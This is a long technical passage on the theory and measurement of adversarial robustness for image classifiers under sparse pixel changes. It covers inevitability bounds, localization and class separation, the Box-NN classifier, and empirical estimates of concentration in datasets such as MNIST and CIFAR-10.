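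That calculation assumes that the adversary knows every chance exactly. In practice, the adversary has to estimate each one by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counting errors. Very small chances take too many trials to estimate, so the practical version gives up if the chance falls too far below ε. Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. Their algorithm succeeds on all but a fraction δ of inputs by changing on the order of √(n ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates, which matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor.

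The attack's running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, so rarer errors slow the adversary down. At an error rate of one in a million, the adversary needs about 100 million random completions to see 100 errors, and it needs fresh estimates at every coordinate. But if a learner's error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, the attack time grows only polynomially with m. To make this attack take exponential time, the defender needs an exponentially small error, which can take exponentially many examples to achieve.

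### What the search needs to know

Neither algorithm uses a classifier's weights or gradients. The adversary must be able to draw random values for each coordinate, query the classifier on any input, and check its answer against the true label.

Obtaining true labels is a serious obstacle for images. If the pixels are independent, random completions look like static, and nobody can say which digit they show. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that the same search can be used to find a change in prediction instead, which needs no true labels, but the new prediction may be correct.

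Without independent coordinates, the procedure of Etesami and colleagues still works, but only if the later coordinates are drawn again after each change. In the earlier example of all-black and all-white images, setting the first coordinate to white makes all later draws white, so a single intervention produces an error, but the result differs from the original black image in all 784 coordinates. This version suits coin tossing, where later messages respond to earlier ones, but it doesn't bound the number of pixels that an adversary must change in a finished image. Etesami and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

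Hard computation can protect some classifiers outside product distributions. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) modifies a natural learning problem so that a classifier can resist adversaries with limited computing power. It also proves that non-trivial robustness of this kind requires some computational hardness. It leaves open whether the same protection is possible for an unmodified task such as image classification.

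## What the theorems assume about data, and when robust classifiers exist

The square-root bound for product distributions requires independent coordinates, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues requires classes that are spread over much of the input space. If the data don't meet these assumptions, a robust classifier may exist, and it may even be simple.

### Two classes that lie far apart

A shorter version of the earlier example has two equally common classes of 100-bit strings. Each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.1 in class A and 0.9 in class B. A majority-vote classifier outputs B when more than half of the bits are 1. A typical member of A has 10 ones, so an adversary has to flip 41 zeros to change the output. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the classifier's error on unaltered inputs is below e^(−51), or less than one in 10²².

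Each bit is 1 in half of all inputs, but any two bits agree in 82% of inputs, compared with 50% if they were independent. The number of ones has a standard deviation of about 40, compared with 5 for independent bits. For longer strings, this standard deviation grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

Such a gap between the classes could not exist if the coordinates were independent. For any classifier that gives each of two answers half the time on a product distribution with 100 coordinates, McDiarmid's inequality implies that changing 23 coordinates is enough to switch the answer on 99% of inputs. In the two-class example, 23 flips can switch the majority vote on fewer than one input in 100,000.

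The class-by-class version of the bound still applies, but it is weak because the error is so small. It limits the mean distance to an error to at most about 52 flips, which is over half of the string. For longer strings, the vote's error falls roughly as e^(−0.51n), so both the bound and the true distance grow in proportion to n. Counting ones achieves error rates this low when the classes are this far apart, although such rates looked unattainable in the previous section.

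A robust classifier need not be so accurate. Pal and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people sometimes confuse a 6 with a badly written 5, yet withstand small changes to most images. The same can happen in the example. If 1% of inputs are ambiguous strings of fair bits, each labelled A or B by a coin toss, the vote errs on 0.5% of inputs. For a product distribution, that error rate would imply a mean distance to an error of at most 16 flips. Typical inputs here are still about 40 flips from any change in the vote, because the mistakes occur only on strings that resemble neither class.

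No classifier could do much better than the vote, because an adversary can make both classes look like fair coin tosses by flipping 40 bits on average. The adversary turns four ninths of the zeros in each member of A into ones, and four ninths of the ones in each member of B into zeros. If the bits were 1 with probability ½ − g in A and ½ + g in B, an attack of this kind would flip about gn bits.

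Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, studied the case where each coordinate says very little about the class. Every coordinate equals μ in one class and −μ in the other, plus independent noise, and μ shrinks like 1/√n. The best possible error without an adversary then settles at a constant as n grows. They proved that √n is a sharp threshold in the limit:

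- If the budget grows like a power of n below ½, some classifier does as well as if there were no adversary. It computes how strongly each coordinate favours one class, discards the b highest and b lowest values, and adds up the rest.
- If the budget grows like a power of n above ½, no classifier beats guessing. The adversary pairs up the two classes so that most coordinates agree, and overwrites those that don't.

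The square root appears in the result because each coordinate provides only weak evidence. In the 100-bit example, by contrast, each bit provides evidence of a fixed strength, so the adversary has to change a fixed fraction of the bits.

### Pixels that repeat one another

Increasing an image's resolution can also create strong dependence between pixels. Replacing each pixel of a 28×28 greyscale digit with a w×w block of identical pixels gives an image with n = 784w² pixels. Shafahi and colleagues call the enlarged data "big MNIST".

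Take w to be odd, and let a classifier first reduce each block to its median value, which for black-and-white images is a majority vote. It then passes the resulting 28×28 image to an ordinary digit classifier. To alter a block's median, an adversary has to change at least (w² + 1)/2 of its pixels. If the small classifier withstands r changed pixels on some digit, the large one therefore withstands

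(r + 1)(w² + 1)/2 − 1

changed pixels on the enlarged digit. For r = 9, this gives:

| Block width w | Pixels n | Changes withstood | 3.04√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 9 | 85 |
| 3 | 7,056 | 49 | 255 |
| 5 | 19,600 | 129 | 425 |
| 11 | 94,864 | 609 | 935 |
| 21 | 345,744 | 2,209 | 1,785 |

The last column is the budget at which at least 99% of inputs would fail if the pixels were independent and the classifier had 1% error. The number of changes withstood grows in proportion to n, so for wide enough blocks it exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

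Even if the original 784 pixels were independent, their copies would not be. The theorem could still apply with each w × w block of copies as one coordinate. Altering 85 blocks would then be enough for 99% of inputs, which means changing up to 85w² pixels, or 11% of the image at every resolution.

Shafahi and colleagues used big MNIST, which enlarges each pixel into a w-by-w block, to show that high dimension alone does not make images harder to defend. They proved that, in Euclidean distance, the perturbation needed to fool every classifier of the enlarged images is exactly w times the one needed for the originals. One half of the proof turns a classifier of large images into a classifier of small images by enlarging its input, so the result has all the weaknesses that small-image classifiers must have. The other half turns a classifier of small images into a classifier of large images by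 averaging each block of the input.

They remark that a similar result is possible for other distances, but averaging fails for sparse changes because one changed pixel alters its block's average, so ten changes can alter ten blocks. Using each block's median instead makes the argument work, but loosens the bound by a factor of about two. If r is the smallest budget at which every classifier of small images fails on a given fraction of them, the corresponding budget for enlarged images lies between r(w² + 1)/2 and rw².

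In their experiments, ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. The researchers attributed this to the training, since the limit for the best classifier had not worsened. But for networks trained on adversarial examples, each doubling of the image's width doubled the Euclidean perturbation they withstood, as the theorem predicts for the limit.

### Localization and concentration of measure

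The theorem for spread-out classes gives no bound for big MNIST when w is more than 1, because the enlarged images fill no volume in the cube and the density bound U is therefore infinite. Localization, which means that most of the probability lies in a set of very small volume, does not depend on the single highest density. Pal and colleagues (2024) call a distribution (C, t, δ)-localized if some set has probability at least 1 − δ and volume at most Ce^(−t).

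Their 2023 paper had called this property "concentration", which can be confusing because other work on robustness, including the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), uses that word for concentration of measure. A distribution is localized if one small set holds most of its probability. Concentration of measure means that every set of moderate probability expands quickly, and whether it holds depends on how changes are measured.

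Pal and colleagues compare the two using inputs spread uniformly over a smaller cube, with every coordinate between 0 and a. As a shrinks, the distribution becomes more localized. But its concentration function is at most 2e^(−b²/n) for every a, because Hamming distance does not depend on the scale of the values.

A distribution can also be localized without being concentrated. If the all-black and all-white images from the earlier example each had probability 1/2, all the probability would lie on two points, but moving from one to the other would take n changes.

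A class spread thinly over the whole cube must be concentrated, so the reverse of that example cannot occur. If the class's density is at most U, any set with half of its probability has volume at least 1/(2U). By Talagrand's inequality, changing up to b of the n coordinates expands that set to cover all but at most 2U²e^(−b²/n) of the class's probability. With U = 2 and n = 784, changing up to 73 coordinates leaves out less than 1%.

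### Why a robust classifier needs a localized class

The first theorem that derives localization from robustness concerns Euclidean distance. In the 2023 paper by Pal and colleagues, all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the data stay well away from its edge. Suppose a classifier withstands changes of size r on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Then in at least one class, it withstands them on all but a fraction δ of that class's inputs, and these robust inputs lie at least r inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class.

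In high dimensions, stripping a layer of thickness r from a region removes almost all of its volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of a set after it grows in every direction, the remaining part has at most (1 − r)ⁿ of the region's volume. For r = 0.1 and n = 784, this is less than one part in 10³⁵. Robustness to a perturbation of size 0.1 therefore requires all but δ of the class to lie in an extremely small set.

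The proof assumes that no perturbation reaches the edge of the input space, so it does not carry over to sparse changes. An adversary can bring any image to the edge of the unit cube by turning one pixel white. In 2024, Pal and colleagues therefore used Talagrand's inequality instead.

The overall failure rate is an average over classes, so some class then has a failure rate of at most δ. Let R be the region with that class's label, and let V be its volume. As in the proof for spread-out classes, the safe inputs are the points more than b changes from everything outside R. By Talagrand's inequality, they have volume at most e^(−b²/n)/(1 − V). They contain at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, so the class is (C, b²/n, δ)-localized with C = 1/(1 − V).

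If there are K equally common classes, the classifier fails on at most a fraction Kδ of each class, and the same argument shows that every class is localized with Kδ in place of δ. The constant C is at most 2 for all classes except possibly one. A classifier that always predicts the same class has V = 1, so the theorem doesn't constrain that class.

This result and the sparse inevitability theorem both use the fact that if R has at most half of the volume, the safe set S has volume at most 2e^(−b²/n). Shafahi and colleagues assume that the class's density never exceeds U and conclude that S has probability at most 2Ue^(−b²/n). Pal and colleagues assume that S has probability at least 1 − δ and conclude that this much probability lies in a very small volume. Together, these imply that U must be at least (1 − δ)e^(b²/n)/2. The inevitability theorem is therefore consistent with the existence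 of robust classifiers, because it gives a weak bound, or none, for the data on which such classifiers exist.

### How much localization the theorem demands

The condition is stronger when b²/n is larger. Pal and colleagues' classifier, described below, has a median certified radius of 13 pixels on MNIST. With b = 13 and n = 784, the factor e^(−b²/n) is 0.81. If R fills half of the cube, the theorem then allows the safe set a volume of up to 1.61, which is no restriction because the whole cube has volume 1.

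A useful bound must also improve on the obvious one. The safe set lies inside R, so its volume cannot exceed V in any case. The theorem adds something only if e^(−b²/n) is below V(1 − V), which is never more than a quarter. The budget must therefore exceed 1.18√n, which means at least 33 changes for 784 coordinates. When R fills half of the cube, the theorem gives these limits:

| Budget b | e^(−b²/n) | Largest possible volume of the safe set |
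|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.81 | no new limit |
| 28 | 0.37 | no new limit |
| 33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 56 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 84 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 |
| 140 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A sharper inequality could not make the conclusion hold at 13 pixels, because a classifier can be robust to 13 changes even when the classes are barely localized. Suppose one class is uniform over the images with at most 378 bright coordinates (values above 0.5) out of 784, and the other is uniform over those with at least 406. A classifier that checks whether at least 392 coordinates are bright makes no errors and withstands 13 changes on every image. Yet each class fills about 17% of the cube, so its density bound U is only about 6.

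Pal and colleagues argue that the theorem shows ImageNet is localized, since people recognise its photographs after a few pixels change, but they say the degree of localization is unknown. At the usual size of 224×224 pixels, though, the theorem implies nothing about localization unless people can still recognise images after an adversary chooses and recolours at least 264 pixels. They may well be able to, but robustness to "a few pixels" is too weak a premise. Pal and colleagues also give a better argument for localization, which is that an image drawn at random from the cube is extremely unlikely to look natural.

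The condition becomes severe when the budget is a fixed share of the coordinates. A classifier can withstand changes to 10% of the n coordinates only if most of a class fits into a volume of order e^(−0.01n), which is about 10⁻²¹⁸ for 50,176 pixels.

### Separated classes are enough

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains all but δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2b changes of any other class's set. They prove that some classifier then withstands b changes on all but a fraction δ + γ of inputs.

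The classifier gives label k to every input within b changes of S_k, unless that input is also within b changes of another class's set. An image in S_k that is more than 2b changes from every other set therefore keeps its label after b changes. The changed image is still within b changes of S_k, and it cannot be within b changes of another set, because the original would then be within 2b changes of that set.

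This proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The classifier is robust because the classes are separated, and the proof doesn't use the volume of the sets. Wide separation does force the sets to have small volume, as the previous theorem shows. In the example with 378 and 406 bright coordinates, each class fills a sixth of the cube, yet the construction withstands 13 changes because the classes are 28 changes apart.

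No construction can work in general with only half as much separation, although Pal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a better one might. Suppose an adversary can change up to 10 pixels, and each class consists of a single image. If the two images differ in 15 pixels, they are more than 10 changes apart, but copying 7 of those pixels from the second image into the first produces a third image that is 7 changes from the first and 8 from the second. The adversary can reach this third image from either class, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them.

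Whether classes are separated depends on how distance is measured. Pal and colleagues give an example in which all coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the first coordinate is nearly zero throughout one class, and the second coordinate is nearly zero throughout the other. If "nearly zero" means a range of width 0.001, each class fills only 0.05% of the space. Against changes of Euclidean size 0.05, some classifier fails on only about 10% of inputs. But a sparse adversary can defeat every classifier by changing one coordinate per input. It makes the two classes indistinguishable by setting the second coordinate of inputs from the first class, and the first coordinate of inputs from the second class, to random nearly-zero values.

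By contrast, two small cubes in opposite corners of the input space are far apart under Hamming distance. Pal and colleagues (2024) describe such an example, although one of their cubes lies outside the permitted range of values. A version inside the range has all values between 0 and 0.3 in one class and between 0.7 and 1 in the other. A classifier that checks whether at least half of the 784 coordinates are bright withstands 391 changes, while the inevitability theorem is vacuous because the density bound is too large.

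*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives an exact condition for a particular classifier to be robust on a finite data set. The classifier withstands b changes on a share 1 − δ of the data if and only if at least that share of the images are correctly labelled and keep their label under any b or fewer changes. This nearly restates the definition of robustness, but it avoids using volume. Volume is useless for a finite data set because any finite list of images has zero volume and so is perfectly localized, whether or not a robust classifier for it exists.

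### A classifier made of boxes

The existence theorem gives no method for finding the sets S_k. For real images, these sets may have very complicated shapes, and computing the Hamming distance to an arbitrary set is hard. Pal and colleagues replace the sets with boxes. A box specifies an interval of allowed values for each coordinate, and its distance from an image is the number of coordinates whose values fall outside their intervals. A program can compute this distance in one pass over the image.

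The Box-NN classifier (for "box nearest neighbours") stores many labelled boxes and gives an image the label of the nearest one. Let d₁ be the distance to that box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. The margin is d₂ − d₁. Changing one coordinate can raise d₁ by at most one and lower d₂ by at most one, so it reduces the margin by at most two. The label therefore cannot change if the adversary changes fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 coordinates. If an image is 4 changes from a box labelled "3" and 31 changes from the nearest box with another label, its margin is 27 and Box-NN certifies it against any 13 changes.

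The certificate can understate the true robustness. Changing one coordinate reduces the margin by two only if the value moves out of the nearest box's interval and into the rival box's. If the rival's interval lies inside the nearest box's, no value can do both, so the change reduces the margin by at most one.

The distance between two boxes is the number of coordinates in which their intervals do not overlap. Coordinates that take similar values in both classes, such as the black corners of digit images, add nothing to this distance. Certifying an image inside its own box against 13 changes requires that, for every box of another class, the image's values lie outside the box's intervals in at least 27 coordinates.

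Training begins with boxes that extend 0.1 to either side of randomly chosen training images. Gradient descent adjusts their edges to increase the average margin on correctly labelled images, with each margin capped at 50 so that a few easy cases don't dominate. The number of coordinates outside a box gives no useful gradient because it doesn't change until a value crosses an edge. During training, Pal and colleagues therefore measure how far each value lies outside its interval, and they soften the choice of the nearest box so that gradient descent can adjust many boxes at once.

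They tested Box-NN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They report that suitable boxes are harder to learn for more complicated data. Two photographs of a dog in different positions may have few pixel values in common, so a box that covers both needs wide intervals, which overlap with those of other classes.

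## Measurements of concentration and localization in image data

Researchers have used samples to estimate how fast sets of images expand, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs or handwritten digits come from. They have also estimated how small a part of the cube each class fills, which determines whether the bound for spread-out classes is informative about real images.

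### Searching for a set that grows slowly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured concentration by searching for the set whose expansion holds the least data, among all sets that hold at least a share ε of the data. If that set holds 1% of the data and its expansion holds 8%, no classifier with an error of at least 1% can have an adversarial risk below 8%. They call the remaining 92% the intrinsic robustness of the data.

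An exact search is impossible because the distribution is unknown and there are too many sets. The researchers therefore used a sample of images and searched only a family of simple sets. In a very flexible family, the search could pick a set that looks isolated in the sample but has many neighbours among new images. The expansions of the sets must also be simple, which is harder to ensure. When the researchers tried sets defined by a neural network, the results did not generalize well to new images.

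They measured changes by L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, and by Euclidean distance. For L∞ distance, they searched sets consisting of everything outside a union of T boxes. For Euclidean distance, they searched unions of T balls. They proved that both estimates converge to the true answer as T grows, if the number of images grows at least as fast as T⁴.

In the L∞ search, a program ranks images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, groups the most crowded ones into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The images outside every box form the candidate error region. The program then adjusts how many images it clusters until about the right share falls outside the boxes. The idea is that an error inside a dense cluster would soon reach the whole cluster, so a robust classifier should make its mistakes in sparsely populated areas.

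Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with networks that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples in 2018. On CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to change by up to 8/255, attacks raised the network's error from 12.7% to 53.0%, while the set they found grew only from 14.2% of images to 29.2%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per value, the network's error rose from 1.2% to 10.7%, and the best set grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. They concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit, but that concentration could not explain the failures on CIFAR-10.

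### What a slow-growing set proves

Any set the search finds defines a hypothetical classifier that gives the correct label outside the set and a wrong label inside it. The adversarial risk of this classifier is the share of images in the expanded set. So if a set grows from 14% of images to 29%, no valid theorem can imply that every classifier with 14% error fails on half of all images at that budget.

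This kind of search can't prove that failure is inevitable, because it may have missed a slower-growing set, either within the chosen family or outside it. The 8.3% for MNIST was therefore not a limit on how well classifiers could do, and a better search soon found much slower growth.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched half-spaces instead. A half-space is the set of images for which a particular weighted sum of the values is below a threshold. If each value may change by up to η, the weighted sum can fall by at most η times the sum of the absolute weights. The expansion is therefore another half-space with a higher threshold, and a program can measure it exactly.

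To choose the weights, the program finds the directions along which the images vary most and raises the entries of each direction to various powers. It sets each candidate's threshold so that the half-space holds the required share of images, then keeps the candidate that grows least. Prescott and colleagues first tested the program on 30,000 points from a 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for which they knew the answer. When every value could change by one standard deviation, the slowest-growing set that starts with half of the probability should expand to hold 84.13% of it. The program found a set that expanded to 84.18%, while the earlier method found only sets that expanded to cover everything.

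They then used the same image data and L∞ budgets as the earlier study, which also covered SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives each set's share of the test images before and after expansion:

| Data | Change allowed per value | Sets outside boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% to 9.92% | 1.27% to 1.98% |
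| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% to 10.17% | 5.23% to 5.56% |

At 8/255, the estimated intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 rose from about 82% to above 93%. The MNIST network, whose adversarial risk was 10.7%, no longer looked close to a limit. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers fail on these images, at least under L∞ distance.

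Their estimates can be wrong for three reasons. The family may not contain the slowest-growing set, the program may miss the best set in the family, and the sample may not represent the distribution. The first two can only make the data look more concentrated than they are. The third can distort the estimate in either direction, but the researchers limited this error by measuring each set on images they had not used to find it.

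The hypothetical classifier may still be impossible to learn, because it must assign the true label to every image outside the chosen set, and the search provides no way to obtain those labels.

### Requiring realistic mistakes

A classifier may also be unlikely to make its mistakes in the slowest-growing set. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two equal-sized Gaussian clusters, one per class. Under Euclidean distance, the slowest-growing small set lies at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class. Almost any learning method would label those points correctly and make its mistakes near the boundary between the clusters.

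They therefore searched only for sets of images that people find hard to label. They used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

An image's uncertainty score is 0 if everyone agrees with its official label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. An image officially labeled "cat" scores 0.5 if 70% of people call it a cat and 20% call it a dog. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. For the most robust networks then available, the misclassified images averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, at least about twice the average for all test images.

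Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with 8% error and a budget of 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so ambiguous images could account for about a third of the gap between that network and the 90% limit.

The 82% is not a proven upper bound either, because the program may have missed a slower-growing set that meets the requirement. The requirement is also based on the mistakes of existing networks, so the limit would not apply to a future classifier that made its mistakes on clearer images.

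Ambiguous images account for less of a classifier's robust error when it may refuse to answer. Zhang and Evans let one network refuse to classify the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, and its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had failed on every image it refused, its robust accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%.

### A limit derived from image generators

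Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, obtained a bound in the other direction, which no classifier can beat if the bound's assumptions hold. Like Fawzi and colleagues, they assumed that a smooth function turns Gaussian random numbers into images, but with a separate function for each class.

Suppose the function that maps Gaussian numbers to images of a class stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Moving the Gaussian numbers by η/L then changes the image by at most η. Among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a given distance. A Euclidean budget of η therefore raises an error rate of Φ(a) to at least Φ(a + η/L), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If L is 15, a budget of 2 raises an error rate of 15%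 to at least 18%.

They estimated L for two image generators by sampling 1,000 points per class, comparing each with 2,000 nearby points and recording the greatest stretching. They used the 99.9th percentile of the results to allow for rare extremes. For ten classes of generated 32×32-pixel photographs, they calculated that a classifier with at least 15% error in each class could have robust accuracy of at most 81.8% against a Euclidean budget of 2. The best network they trained on such images reached 49.1%. For generated digits and a budget of 3, the limit was 97.2% and the best network reached 58.9%.

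Sampling can miss the greatest stretching, so these values of L are probably too low. A higher L would raise the calculated limit and widen the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the networks using only altered images that the generator could produce. The networks were much more robust to these restricted attacks, and on the generated photographs they came close to the calculated limit. Under the error-region definition, the true limit on robustness is at least as high as a network's robustness to the restricted attacks. This is because correcting the network's answers on all images that the generator can't produce would leave its ordinary error unchanged, and only the restricted attacks could then succeed.

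The theorem applies to real photographs only to the extent that the generator reproduces their distribution. The searches for slow-growing sets use real images but cannot prove that attacks must succeed.

### Why Hamming distance needs a different search

No published study appears to have estimated the concentration of image data under Hamming distance. The L∞ results can't substitute for such an estimate, because a set that grows slowly under one distance may grow very quickly under the other.

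Suppose one pixel near the corner of a digit image is white in 1% of images and black in the rest. An adversary who can change each pixel value by at most 0.3 can't turn that pixel from black to white, so the set of images where it is white doesn't grow. But a sparse adversary can move every image into this set by changing only that pixel.

The half-space search tends to find sets of this kind. Prescott and colleagues prove that for independent Gaussian values of equal spread, a slowest-growing set under L∞ distance is a half-space that depends on a single coordinate. Under Hamming distance, any point can reach that half-space by changing that one coordinate. For image data, their program searches for pixel weights that make the spread of the weighted sum large relative to the total absolute weight, which can favour a small group of pixels that vary a lot.

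A search under Hamming distance would need sets that depend on many coordinates, with no small group of coordinates having much influence. Half-spaces could still be used. A program would find an image's distance from a half-space by sorting the coordinates by how much changing each could lower the weighted sum, then counting how many must change for the image to enter the half-space. But the expansion of a half-space under Hamming distance is generally not another half-space, so Prescott and colleagues' guarantee for estimates from samples does not carry over directly.

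The darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs would be a natural first set to test. Coordinate values lie between 0 and 1, so changing 168 of the 3,072 coordinates can lower a photograph's average value by at most 0.055. If the coordinates were independent, these averages would have a standard deviation of at most 0.009, and 168 changes would bring at least 99% of images into the set. Real photographs range from dark to bright, so most would probably need more than 168 changes to enter it. If so, this set alone would show that the bound for product distributions does not hold for CIFAR-10.

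Boxes are another possible family, since Pal and colleagues showed that the Hamming distance to a box is easy to compute. The boxes would have to restrict many coordinates, because an adversary can enter a box that restricts only ten coordinates by changing at most ten of them. Balls around training images would be less useful than for Euclidean distance, because two photographs of the same scene can differ slightly in almost every value, which would put them almost as far apart as possible in Hamming distance.

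Measured distances between classes give some indirect information. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the smallest total absolute difference between images of different classes in several data sets. For 10,000 MNIST images it is 19.16. No pixel value can differ by more than 1, so any two of these images from different classes differ in at least 20 pixels. The same reasoning gives at least 25 pixels for Fashion-MNIST. The smallest difference for CIFAR-10 is 130.77, so images from different classes differ in at least 131 coordinates, and therefore in at least 44 pixels, because each pixel has three coordinates.

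A classifier that had memorised those 10,000 digits could therefore withstand nine pixel changes in each of them, but this does not establish how robust it would be on new digits.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses distances between classes to calculate the lowest error that any two-class classifier can have under attack. The calculation pairs images from the two classes that an adversary could make identical, since any classifier must then be wrong about one image in each pair. The paper applies this method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the adversary could change at most nine pixels per image, there would be no such pairs among the 10,000 digits, so the lower bound on the error would be zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the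 transport approach to losses other than a count of mistakes, which doesn't affect this result.

### How small a part of the cube each class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization, the extent to which each class is confined to a small volume. They used three collections of colour images: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators, labelled by generator (ResynthDB). They shrank the same images to several sizes to vary the number of coordinates n without changing the subjects.

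For each class, they drew the smallest box containing all the class's images, with sides along the directions in which the class varies. They wrote the box's volume, which is the product of its side lengths, as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller share of the cube. A typical side has length e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube.

A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than coordinates, because the images then lie on a flat surface. At 96×96 pixels, a colour image has 27,648 coordinates, while VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered versions of each seed photograph, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and compression, to reach at least 30,000 images per class. They did the same for the other collections with fewer versions of each image. The table shows the average λ for a class and the λ of a box around images from the whole collection:

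| Collection | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For the seeds, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 to about 0.05 at 96×96. Because λ also rises, the volume falls faster than exponentially as coordinates are added. This is probably partly because neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, so the extra coordinates add directions in which images barely vary.

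Much of this localization is common to all images in a collection. At 96×96, the box around all the seed images already has a λ of 2.31, and looking at one class at a time adds only 0.60. The figures are therefore mainly evidence that images fill little of the cube, and are weaker evidence about whether the classes are far apart. A robust classifier also needs separated classes, a condition that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard as generally intractable to check for real images.

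The exact values of λ are uncertain. A hundred versions of one photograph vary less than a hundred separate photographs, which makes the box too small and λ too high. But some alterations may go beyond the natural variety of the class, and a box that contains every image is larger than a set that contains most of them. The researchers describe the altered images as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

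Some of the rise in λ may also come from having barely more images than coordinates, which makes the box look too thin in the directions with the least variation. For 30,000 independent Gaussian images, a standard random-matrix result implies that this effect adds about 0.4 to λ at 96×96 but only 0.03 at 32×32. The effect could be larger here because the images aren't independent, but it would have to be much larger to explain the total rise of 2.11 for the seeds.

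### What λ implies for the sparse bound

If a class fits in a volume of e^(−λn), its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere, so the density bound U is at least that large. As described earlier, the sparse theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then gives no guarantee unless the budget exceeds about n√λ. For 32×32 seed images, n is 3,072 and the average λ is 0.80, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless the adversary can change more than about 2,750 coordinates, or 89% of the image. If λ is 1 or more, it gives no guarantee at any budget.

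Neither paper contains this calculation, which puts the λ values of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues into the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. The sharper form of Talagrand's inequality, described earlier, lowers the threshold to about n√(λ/2) + 0.59√n. The table shows the smallest budget at which each version could guarantee anything for a seed class with the average λ:

| Image size | Coordinates | λ | Original theorem | Sharper inequality |
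|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.80 | about 2,750 | about 1,980 |
| 48×48 | 6,912 | 1.34 | no bound | about 5,710 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.82 | no bound | about 11,790 |
| 96×96 | 27,648 | 2.91 | no bound | no bound |

These thresholds assume the smallest density bound that the volume allows. A class whose density varies within its box has a higher U and needs an even larger budget.

Counting whole pixels weakens the bound further. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the original theorem could give a bound only if λ were below one third. The sharper inequality would need λ below about two thirds, but the average seed class has a λ above both limits.

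The uncertainty in λ makes little difference to this conclusion. If the true value for 32×32 seed images were 0.40, half the estimate, the original theorem would still need a budget of more than 1,940 coordinates. It would not imply anything about changes to 10% of the coordinates unless λ were below 0.01, which means that a typical side of the box would span at least 99% of the cube's side.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reached a similar result for Euclidean distance. With λ at 0.80, their version of the bound requires a mean squared change of about 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its full range. The attacks in their experiments typically required between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

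## The bounds beside attacks and guarantees on images

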